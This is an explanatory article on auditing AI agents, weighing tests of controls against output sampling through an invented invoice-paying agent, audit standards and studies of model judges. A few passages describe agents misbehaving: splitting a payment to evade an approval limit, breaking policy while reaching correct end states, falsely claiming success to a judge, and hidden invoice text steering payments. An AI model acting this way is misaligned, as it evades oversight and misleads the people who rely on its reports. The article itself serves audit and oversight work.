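# Auditing AI agents by testing controls instead of sampling their outputs

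## The two kinds of audit evidence and how they apply to an AI agent

An audit is an independent check of whether an organisation's claims about itself are true. The most familiar kind checks whether its accounts are right. Auditors of accounts gather evidence in two ways. They test controls by checking whether the safeguards in a process worked, and they test outputs by checking whether individual results of the process are right. Companies have begun to give AI agents work such as paying suppliers, and an auditor of an agent has to decide how much to rely on tests of the safeguards around it and how much on direct checks of what it did.

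An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as paying an invoice, with little human supervision between steps. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, similarly describes an agentic system as one that pursues a goal across several steps without step-by-step human instruction (*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, 2026). In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that a system becomes more agentic as its objective gets vaguer, its effects more direct and its planning longer. Their example of a highly agentic system is a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no human approval in between. A classifier that scores applications for a person who makes the decision is much less agentic, and they think an ordinary model audit is enough for it.

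Finance agents are already on sale. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* lists several, including a set that the software company BlackLine made generally available in July 2026. It also cites a March 2026 KPMG survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders, in which active use of AI in finance had risen from 30% in 2024 to 75%. Only 42% of the leaders described their organisations as fully ready for assurance. The usage figures cover all kinds of AI, so they overstate how many companies let an agent act. But *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), from the consultancy Uniqus, describes agents that read invoices, apply cash and initiate actions as current practice.

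### Controls, deviations and wrong outcomes

A control is a safeguard meant to prevent or catch errors. Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, expects most organisations with agents to have a few already, such as human approval before high-impact actions, activity logs, and role-based access rights. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed governance layer for companies, gives a longer list that includes transaction limits, lists of permitted tools, and procedures for interrupting an agent or reversing its actions. A spending limit stops a bad payment before it is sent, while a log only records what happened, though other controls and the auditor depend on that record. The log of most interest is the trace, which records the sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the system under audit usually generates this evidence itself,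 and the agent, its provider or its host could alter it.

Auditors use a test of controls to check whether a control is well designed and whether it worked throughout the period. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or catch the error if people or software operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether they did so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control, a design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the existing one would not meet its objective even when it operates as designed. Operation is deficient if a properly designed control does not run as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so. Suppose a company wants to stop its agent from overpaying on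 small invoices. A spending limit of $10,000 would be a design failure because it is too high to catch those overpayments. If the limit were the right size but an engineer switched it off for a weekend, the failure would be in operation.

A deviation, in auditing, is an occasion when a control should have run but did not, or did not run as prescribed. The second case matters for human approvals. The CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, an alert to American audit firms, warns that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review worked. A manager who clicks "approve" on every payment an agent proposes leaves a complete set of approvals but may not have reviewed any of the payments.

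An output test, which financial auditors call a substantive test, checks whether individual results are right. For example, the auditor picks payments and compares each one with the order, delivery record and contract to decide whether the agent should have paid that amount to that supplier. The test is meant to find wrong outcomes, meaning agent actions or results that are incorrect or forbidden, regardless of how the controls performed. This category is wider than the misstatements financial auditors look for, because an agent can pay and record the right sum and still do something forbidden along the way, such as opening payroll files it had no permission to read.

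A deviation from a control does not always produce a wrong outcome. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that shows no evidence of the required approval but was still properly authorised and recorded. According to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, a deviation results in a misstatement only if both occur on the same transaction, so auditors ordinarily expect misstatements at a lower rate than deviations. A control can also run exactly as prescribed and still let an error through.

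In the records behind *Soei* (2026), a system for tracing the work of software-writing agents, about one in four episodes in which an agent changed code ended without verification of the change, even though every episode ended with a human. This figure is close to a deviation rate, though strictly it is one only where a rule required verification. It doesn't measure how much of the code was faulty.

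### An invented example: the agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's agent pays 100,000 invoices a month. Without any controls, it would make 220 wrong payments. An automated second check is designed to catch 200 of these, such as payments that do not match the purchase order. No control addresses the other 20, such as payments to a real supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed.

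The second check does not run on every invoice. It skips 5% of them, perhaps because a server times out. When it does run, it catches 90% of the errors it exists to catch, and the company corrects those before any money leaves. The example ignores false alarms. If the skips are unrelated to the errors, the month goes as follows:

- The check skips 5% of the 200 targeted errors: 200 × 0.05 = 10 wrong payments go through.
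- It runs on the other 190 and catches 190 × 0.90 = 171, so 190 − 171 = 19 go through.
- Nothing stands in the way of the 20 errors without a control, and all 20 go through.

| Kind of error | Before any control | Check skipped | Check ran and caught it | Check ran and missed it | Wrong payments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by the check | 200 | 10 | 171 | 19 | 29 |
| No control addresses it | 20 | – | – | – | 20 |
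| Total | 220 | 10 | 171 | 19 | 49 |

The total is 10 + 19 + 20 = 49 wrong payments, or 0.049% of all invoices. The deviation rate is about a hundred times higher. The check skipped 5,000 invoices, and 4,990 of those contained no error of the kind it looks for. An auditor who counted every skip would list 5,000 deviations, of which only 10 led to wrong payments. Deviations did not contribute to the other 39 wrong payments.

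Repairs to different parts of the system therefore have quite different effects. If the company made the check run on every invoice, the check would still miss 20 of the 200 targeted errors, and with the 20 uncontrolled ones, 40 wrong payments would remain. If the check were skipped as often as now but caught every error when it ran, 30 would remain. If the company instead added a control for the neglected kind of error, with the same skip rate and catch rate as the existing check, about 32 would remain. A count of deviations measures how often the check fails to run, and fixing that is the least valuable of the three repairs here, though other numbers would give another ranking.

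The result depends heavily on the assumption that skips are unrelated to errors. Long, untidy invoices may be both the ones on which the server times out and the ones the agent gets wrong. With the same 5% deviation rate, the company could end the month with as few as 40 wrong payments, if none of the 200 targeted errors falls among the 5,000 skipped invoices, or as many as 220, if all of them do. It would also have 220 with no check at all.

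The type of check determines whether the 19 misses count as a failure of design or of operation. A check with fixed rules gives the same invoice the same answer every time, so a miss is a design failure. A check that is itself a language model may catch an error on Monday and pass an identical one on Tuesday, despite running as prescribed on both days. The FRC describes the behaviour of such models as inherently probabilistic and not fully predictable. The distinction auditors make between design and operation is less clear for such controls.

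### Three rules from the audit of accounts

The PCAOB's *AS 2301* sets the rules for how the two kinds of evidence relate in audits of company accounts. The standard covers how auditors respond to the risk that accounts contain material errors.

Auditors may not conclude that a control is effective just because their output tests found no errors; they have to test the control directly (paragraph .23). For example, suppose an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen payments made by the invoice agent and judges each one correctly. If the second check works as described, the sample will contain no wrong payments about 95 times in 100. If the check is off for the entire month, the sample will still contain none about 80 times in 100, so a clean sample is only weak evidence that the check was working. Even a clean result for all 100,000 payments would not show that it was working, because the suppliers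 might have sent nothing that month for it to catch.

Under this rule, output tests still provide some evidence about controls. The PCAOB lets auditors consider a clean result when deciding how much to test a control, and it treats a material misstatement that the company's own controls would not have detected as a sign of a serious weakness. An error is therefore stronger evidence against a control than a clean result is for it. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to stop an error and on how large that error could be, not on whether one has occurred.

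Under paragraph .36, auditors should test outputs for every relevant assertion about every significant account, however low they assess the risk that controls will fail. An assertion is a claim implicit in the accounts, such as that the recorded payments took place. The PCAOB bases the need for these tests partly on the inherent limits of controls, which managers can override and which break down when people make mistakes. Output tests are also needed for a more ordinary reason. In the invoice example, auditors could confirm that the second check worked every time and still learn nothing about the 20 payments that no control addresses. Someone carefully reviewing the design might notice the gap, but only if they thought of that kind of fraud. An auditor who compares payments with bank details confirmed by the suppliers can find the fraud without having foreseen that a control was missing.

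An auditor who has tested controls and found them effective may do less output testing. The FRC takes a similar approach to the AI tools that audit firms use. If a tool produces consistently good outputs in testing and staff know how to use it, a lighter review of its later outputs may be appropriate. If users write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence and the review may need to be more extensive. For both output testing and reviews of AI tools, the regulator leaves the amount of work to professional judgment.

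Paragraph .17 covers the opposite case, in which output tests alone cannot provide enough evidence and auditors must test controls. The PCAOB notes that this may happen when a company initiates, records, processes or reports much of the relevant information electronically. The evidence may then exist only in electronic form, and its worth usually depends on controls over its accuracy and completeness. An agent can make this problem acute. If the invoice agent can also edit purchase orders, a payment may match its order only because the agent changed the order, and comparing more payments with their orders would not reveal this. The auditor needs to know whether a control prevented the agent from editing orders, or needs a record the agent could not alter, such as a statement from the supplier. Where such outside records exist, output tests may still be enough, so electronic processing alone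 does not mean that auditors must test controls.

These rules bind auditors of public companies' accounts and apply only by analogy to an agent that writes software or answers customers. The PCAOB has no current project to rewrite AS 2301. The agenda in its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* includes a plan for staff guidance on the use of what the PCAOB calls "super intelligence" by companies and auditors.

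### The dispute over agents

People who write about overseeing agents disagree on which evidence auditors should mainly rely on. The case for controls starts from the fact that agents act as well as write, so in *AGL-1* the problem of governance "shifts from output review to action control". Uniqus likewise expects management to prove that controls over the whole workflow exist and operate. Sphere Partners, another consultancy, argues in *How to Audit AI Agent Decisions in Banking (A Practical Framework)* that auditors should sample decisions, because an agent has no single behaviour to audit, only thousands of decisions, each with its own prompt and retrieved documents. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) supports independent evidence about results in software, and recommends that organisations not accept a coding agent's own tests as grounds for release. It also found that independent evidence,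 when used as is, blocked correct programs, almost always because the tests themselves were invalid. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) takes a third position, that deciding on an action in advance and checking its outcome independently are both necessary and neither provides what the other does. Some would widen the audit beyond the agent. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discuss the case for auditing the organisations that build AI instead of individual models, and the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* extends to a developer's information security and safety decisions, which are much closer to controls than to outputs.

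## Sampling an agent's outputs and judging them

In an output test, the auditor defines a population of cases, draws a sample, judges each sampled case and projects the result to the whole population. When an agent is nearly always right, the auditor needs a very large sample to find its errors, and even a judge who is rarely wrong may flag far more correct outputs than incorrect ones.

### From the population to the projection

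The population is the set of cases the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. For the invoice agent, it could be the 100,000 payments in a month. If the auditor also wants to know whether the agent took forbidden steps, the population should be the traces behind those payments. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors must make sure the population suits the specific objective of the test.

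The auditor then selects cases using a method that gives every item a chance of being chosen, such as random selection. Taking 60 payments from one Tuesday would exclude payments from every other day. This matters for agents because a new model or prompt can change their behaviour overnight. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updated the model without notice.

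To judge a payment, the auditor compares the amount, the supplier and the bank details with evidence that the agent did not produce. When that evidence is missing, the auditor should ask whether the conclusion would change if the payment were wrong. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence. The PCAOB also wants auditors to consider why they could not examine the item, since the reason may bear on the risk of fraud.

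The last step is to project the errors found in the sample onto the whole population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. The projected overstatement is 20 times as large, or $60,000. The auditor compares this figure with the tolerable misstatement, which is the most error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. The auditor also considers the nature of the errors, because fraud ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than a mistake does.

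### How large a clean sample has to be

Sampling risk is the chance that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would from checking every case. The auditor may reject accounts that are right or accept accounts that are wrong. The PCAOB treats a mistaken rejection mainly as a matter of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily correct it. A mistaken acceptance means the audit missed an error.

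With a reliable agent, the usual danger is a sample that contains no errors at all. Suppose a share p of the agent's outputs is wrong and the auditor draws n outputs at random. Each one is right with probability 1 − p, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong output, the auditor needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

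The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. It also means that after n cases with no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

The invoice agent makes 49 wrong payments in 100,000, so p is 0.00049.

| Random payments examined | Chance of at least one wrong payment | Wrong payments a month that a clean sample cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
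|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | up to about 4,900 |
| 300 | 14% | up to about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 39% | up to about 300 |
| 6,100 | 95% | up to about 49 |

A sample of 60 will therefore almost certainly contain no errors, but that result is also compatible with an error rate a hundred times the real one. Sixty cases are enough to notice that an agent has broken down, but not to show that it is accurate.

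Finding one error is also easier than measuring how many there are. A sample of 6,100 payments contains three wrong ones on average. If the auditor finds exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the month's total number of wrong payments runs from about 10 to about 144.

These figures describe a past month. To learn how an agent will behave after a change, testers can run it many times on the same task, since its behaviour varies from run to run. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 a run, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs, and a sequential test that stops once the evidence is sufficient, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in the experiments.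 But for the invoice agent, a 10-point fall would mean 10,000 more wrong payments a month, so a test designed to detect falls of that size could not confirm an error rate as low as 0.049%.

### Sampling by risk and checking every case

The PCAOB expects auditors to examine every item where they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as a payment large enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. They can divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group separately, which may reduce the total number of items they need to sample.

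Suppose 2,000 of the month's payments go to suppliers whose bank details changed recently, and all 20 of the errors that no control addresses are among them. The error rate in this group is 1%, so a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A random sample of 300 from all the month's payments would include a wrong payment only 14% of the time. This improvement depends on the auditor guessing correctly where to look. The other 29 wrong payments are among the remaining 98,000, and a further sample of 300 from those would include one less than 9% of the time.

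The auditor also has to project the errors in each group separately. If the 300 sampled risky payments contain three errors and the 300 sampled ordinary ones contain none, the auditor projects 20 errors among all the risky payments and none among the rest. Pooling the two samples would give three errors in 600 and a projection of 500 for the month, which is 25 times too high.

A computer can compare all 100,000 payments with their purchase orders, which removes sampling risk. But the PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure is wrong for the purpose or the auditor fails to recognise an error in a document. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk. Comparing payments with orders would miss any payment to a fraudster's account if the amount and the supplier's name matched. If the comparison used the same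 rules as the company's own second check, it would also miss the 19 errors that the second check failed to catch when it ran.

### Actions that the record leaves out

A sample of recorded actions cannot reveal an unrecorded one, however large the sample. Paragraph .17 of the PCAOB's sampling standard applies this point to accounts. An auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and must instead sample a source that would include them. For example, the auditor can sample later cash payments to find purchases missing from the amounts a company owes, or shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

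For the invoice agent, the auditor could start from the bank statement and look for the trace behind each payment. A payment without a trace might come from an agent that acted outside its logging system. The auditor could also start from the invoices that suppliers sent, to find any that the agent never processed. Payments are easier to check than some other actions because a bank keeps its own record of them. If an agent opened a payroll file and changed nothing, the only record might be the payroll system's access log, and the auditor would have to test controls to find out whether that log is complete.

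### How judging errors distort the result

The calculations so far assume that the auditor recognises every wrong payment, but both human and model judges sometimes pass a wrong outcome or flag a right one. A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong outcomes it flags, and its false-flag rate is the share of right outcomes it flags. Many papers report specificity, which is one minus the false-flag rate.

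Suppose an auditor gives the sample of 6,100 payments, three of them wrong, to a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-flag rate.

- The judge flags 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 wrong payments on average.
- The judge also flags 6,097 × 0.01 = 61 right ones.

Only about 2 of the roughly 63 flags are genuine. An auditor who reported the flag rate as the agent's error rate would report 1.04%, about 21 times the true rate. The judge also misses some errors, so the auditor needs a larger sample. A random payment is both wrong and flagged with probability p × sensitivity, so a 95% chance of at least one genuine flag requires about 7,600 payments instead of 6,100.

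If people recheck the flags, the false ones cost only time. If nobody does, the auditor can try to correct the flag rate by calculation. Let m be the measured flag rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-flag rate. Flags come from wrong outcomes and from right ones:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p), and therefore p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, as an estimate of a failure rate. In the example, the correction gives (0.01039 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.00049, the true rate.

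The corrected error rate is right only because the example supplies the exact false-flag rate. An auditor who thought the false-flag rate was 0.9% would get a corrected error rate of 0.18%, nearly four times too high, and one who thought it was 1.1% would get a negative result. To measure the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 correct payments, six times as many as are in the sample. The number of false flags also typically varies by about eight from one sample to the next, by chance, and there are only two or three genuine flags to find. For errors this rare, rechecking the flags by hand is a much better use of people's time.

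Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires enough wrong cases to test the judge on, and the 6,100 payments contain only about three. An auditor could collect old errors or plant new ones, but planted errors may be easier for a judge to catch than real ones.

Researchers who use the correction run into the same limits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that decides whether two review comments make a similar point. The model had 87.1% sensitivity and a 3.2% false-flag rate on human-labelled pairs. The researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%, and they had to assume that both error rates stayed the same across all 65,704 pairs. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is only slightly above the false-flag rate.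 *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore reports a confidence interval with the corrected estimate and proposes a way to choose the human-labelled cases to shorten the interval.

The correction is more useful when errors are common. It does not help if the judge flags nothing, because then there is no measured rate to correct.

### How often people and models misjudge agents

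Most studies of model judges treat human labels as the truth, so the reliability of those labels matters. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. When two people labelled the same run, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reviewed 30 runs that those experts had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines. In the same paper, outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after reading a model's reasoning. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, because the model had pointed out something the annotators had missed. Some annotators may have deferred to the model, but people do seem to approve a good deal of faulty work.

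*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports the same weakness in a test of an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Two people independently read 80 conversations. One flagged 15 defects and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, the defect was real and one reader had missed it.

People do better when the question is narrow. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the paper's authors checked 208 instances of agent behaviour against the text of four policies and disagreed on only one. On the same material, the model judge they were evaluating caught 90% of the violations, but only 24% of its flags were right, and none were right on one policy that the paper classes as critical.

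Some published results allow a direct comparison of sensitivity and false-flag rates. In the table below, a wrong case is a failed task for Rosset and colleagues, a broken policy in *PROBE* and in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), and an unsafe response in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). Several percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Study and date | Judge | Human-labelled cases | Wrong cases flagged | Right cases flagged |
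|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, April 2026 | WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 140 and 106 runs | 55% and 40% | 24% and 12% |
| Same | WebJudge, o4-mini | same runs | 78% and 60% | 33% and 12% |
| Same | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | same runs | 99% and 92% | 32% and 31% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, May 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 855 pairs, three kinds of judgment | 95% to 100% | 5% to 17% |
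| *PROBE*, October 2026 | Model judge for four policies | 207 instances | 90% | about 73% |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, October 2026 | Committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 30 runs | 1 of 5 | 2 of 25 |

The committee used the newest models in the table and missed the largest share of wrong cases, though five violations are too few to establish a rate. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier is good at catching failures, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. Even a 5% false-flag rate would produce about 5,000 false flags a month for the invoice agent. Matching a payment to an order is more clear-cut than most tasks in the table, so a judge might do better on it, but the 1% in the worked example is optimistic compared with these results.

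Some judges do much better. In *CUA-Universe* (September 2026), a paper on agents that operate desktop software, three people rescored runs from 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, 475 were full successes and the other five were partial ones. Of 480 that it had rejected, 25 were full successes. The researchers tested the judge in the environment where they use it, so these results do not show how it would perform on an unfamiliar kind of work.

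A newer model does not necessarily make a better judge. When Rosset and colleagues switched the older WebVoyager judge to GPT-5.2, it passed fewer of the failed runs in their first set (10%, down from 45%) but rejected more of the successful ones (44%, up from 24%). They credit their own verifier's results mainly to its design, which looks for the most relevant screenshots for each task requirement.

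*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, May 2025) provides the clearest example of how much it matters how the judging is designed. It is a set of 148 agent traces in which people marked 841 errors. At its release, the best model scored 11% on identifying both the place and the type of an error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, May 2026) reports newer scores. GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% on research tasks and 1.4% on longer software tasks when it read each trace in one go, but 61.6% and 63.8% when it judged each step separately and further checks covered the whole trace. The paper's researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools. They also found inconsistencies in the human labels. In one trace, the annotators blamed the same malformed tool call sometimes on the model and sometimes on the tool.

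Other judges also have trouble with errors that extend over many steps. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 200 instances of coding agents' behaviour. Model judges agreed strongly with them on questions such as whether an agent had read files it should not have, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

Model judges can also accept an agent's false claims. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed success. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. None of the 12 judges they tested in April 2025 had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were failures. To guard against this, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, lets nothing the agent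 wrote overrule a comparison of the database before and after the run if that comparison can settle the question.

A judge's findings are useful only if someone receives them. Zhang, Wang and Lei compared the automatic quality gate on the ordering agent with a full human review of its test conversations. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. The underlying model had flagged many of them. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had no category for such defects, so it marked 113 of the 114 as "brand voice" problems. The gate did not use those scores, and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult cases, so the gate might have caught a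 larger share in ordinary use.

Studies often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, which can be misleading when errors are rare. A judge that passed every invoice would agree with the truth 99.951% of the time and catch no errors. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model judge and a rule-based measure agreed on whether the evidence supported an answer in 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. Model judges also differ from one another. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study in which Chou found only moderate consistency among model judges of code quality and concluded that users could not treat them as interchangeable.

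### Graders that pass wrong work

Benchmarks for agents use graders, usually programs, to decide whether an agent completed a task. These benchmarks are the closest existing thing to large-scale output tests, and researchers have begun to audit them. In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues published an audit of the graders of six benchmarks. They gave each grader work they knew was right or wrong and recorded the result.

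On Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task, 27 of the 82 audited programs passed incorrect work or rejected correct work. One program, meant to check a data-processing job that assigned transactions to customers, compared five totals and gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". An invoice audit that only checked whether the month's payments added up would have the same flaw. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to the reference solution even after the researchers removed part of it.

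Another benchmark in their audit, MCP-Atlas, uses a single model judge for all 500 tasks. When the researchers submitted identical input twice, with the model's randomness set to zero, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge also rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40. A judge like this would have trouble applying a payment tolerance written into a contract.

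Two terminal-based benchmarks did better, with confirmed defects in 6 of 66 tasks and 3 of 70. Graders can also be too strict. The grading programs in Lù and colleagues' study rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, in one case because the agent answered in a full sentence instead of giving only a park's name. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) had people check every run that passed the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. They found no false passes, but about 35 of the runs that the scripts had failed were correct.

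An auditor needs to know whether a grader tends to reject good work or pass bad work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs, all of which benchmarks had scored as failures, so it could find only the first kind of mistake. The second is more serious in an audit. Two judge models from different companies disagreed about the verdict or its cause on 74 of the 150 runs.

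### Right results reached by forbidden steps

An agent can reach the right result by breaking the rules. Suppose the invoice agent has to pay a supplier $12,000 and needs human approval for any payment above $10,000. It sends two payments of $6,000. The supplier receives the right amount and the balance in the accounts is correct, but nobody approved the payment. A test that compares the total paid with the order would find no error.

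Two studies from March 2026 suggest that such results are common in customer-service tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders under a written policy. The benchmark counts a run as a success mainly if it ends in the right state. GPT-5 then checked the successful runs against six further requirements, such as obeying the policy, describing it truthfully and doing what the agent told the customer it had done. The share of successes that failed at least one requirement ranged from 27% when GPT-5 was the agent to 78% when Mistral-Large-3 was. The extra requirements also changed the ranking. On shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by end state alone but fell behind it once the six requirements applied.

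The researchers read all 131 of the flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They did not read the unflagged successes in the same way, so the judge may have missed other violations. The range of 27% to 78% also includes violations other than forbidden actions, such as false statements about the policy, which made up nearly half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations. These statements matter to a customer, but they are different from issuing a prohibited refund.

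*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on a later version of the benchmark. The most common violation in the study was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The instructions forbade this, but it is hard to see what harm it does. An auditor therefore can't conclude much from a high violation rate without knowing which rules the agent broke.

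To find cases where an agent reached the right result by forbidden steps, the auditor needs to decide in advance which steps are forbidden, then examine the trace as well as the final state. A program with fixed rules can do part of this work, such as consistently listing every pair of same-day payments to one supplier that together exceed the approval limit. But a person or a model has to judge whether an agent described a refund policy truthfully.

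### What a model judge adds

An auditor could use a model judge to examine all 100,000 payments instead of a sample. A judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-flag rate would flag about 39 of the 49 wrong payments and about 1,000 correct ones. If people rechecked those roughly 1,040 flagged payments without making mistakes, they would find about 39 errors. They would find about three by examining 6,100 random payments.

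This method would still miss ten wrong payments, which would now be harder to find. They would be among nearly 99,000 payments that the judge had passed, and the auditor would need to sample about 26,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. A smaller sample of passed payments is still worth taking because it could reveal that the judge is missing far more than expected. Zhang, Wang and Lei recommend using automated judges to catch known problems that recur, and having people read whole conversations to find new ones.

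An average sensitivity can also hide a type of error that the judge never catches. A judge that reads only the agent's trace, the invoice and the purchase order cannot tell that a fraudster changed a supplier's bank details. It might catch none of the 20 wrong payments caused by this fraud and all 29 of the others, for an overall sensitivity of 59%. Neither a larger sample nor a better model would help, because the documents contain no sign of the fraud.

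## Testing whether an agent's controls work

Before looking at any payments, an auditor who tests controls identifies the ways a payment could go wrong. The auditor then finds the control meant to deal with each risk, decides whether its design is good enough, and gathers evidence that it worked. The PCAOB requires this evidence to cover the entire period of reliance and to be more persuasive the more the auditor relies on the control.

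### Matching controls to risks

To find likely sources of error, the PCAOB suggests that auditors ask themselves "what could go wrong?" within each account. For the invoice agent, part of the answer might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Control | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an amount that does not match the purchase order | Automated second check | Fixed rule or model, depending on how the company built it |
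| The agent edits a purchase order to match a payment | The agent's account can read orders but not change them | Fixed rule |
| The agent makes a large payment that nobody has reviewed | Payments above $10,000 wait for a manager | Fixed rule, then human approval |
| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay another account | A model screens incoming invoices for such instructions | Model-based check |
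| A fraudster changes a real supplier's bank details | None | – |

Auditors need to test only the controls that matter to their conclusion. When addressing a risk takes two controls together, the PCAOB treats them as a single procedure. The software has to hold a large payment and the manager has to review it, so a failure of either control counts as a deviation.

The middle column should name something that acts on payments. A restriction on the agent's account stops it from editing orders, whereas a written policy only forbids it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly argues that auditing an AI developer's governance alone cannot validate its classifiers or monitoring systems, which requires evidence from the systems themselves.

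The last row is a design deficiency, but it appears in the table only if someone thinks of the risk. COSO is the American body whose framework for internal control many companies use. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends asking "What if…" questions about each use of AI to find hidden dependencies and unusual cases. It also recommends that companies consider how people could use forged records or crafted prompts to commit fraud.

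### Walking one invoice through the process

To test a control's design, the auditor usually performs a walkthrough, which means following one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. The PCAOB says a walkthrough is ordinarily enough if it includes questioning staff, observing their work and inspecting documents.

An auditor might trace a $4,000 invoice that arrived by email, looking at the text the agent extracted, the order it retrieved, the payment it proposed, the result of the second check and the instruction to the bank. At each step, the auditor asks what would stop a mistake and what happens if that safeguard does not respond.

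In the example, the second question would expose a flaw. When the server behind the second check times out, the payment goes ahead, although the company could have made it wait. In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for planning agent deployments, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) want every control's specification to include how the control behaves when it fails. By asking about this, an auditor could learn from a single invoice why the check skips some payments, though not how many.

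The auditor should also ask questions that go beyond the chosen transaction, since these can show where a necessary control is missing. If the auditor asks where the agent gets a supplier's account number and who can change it, a clerk might explain that staff update it whenever the supplier emails them. No control addresses this gap, which led to the 20 wrong payments. An audit of controls can find it only in the list of risks or in the walkthrough.

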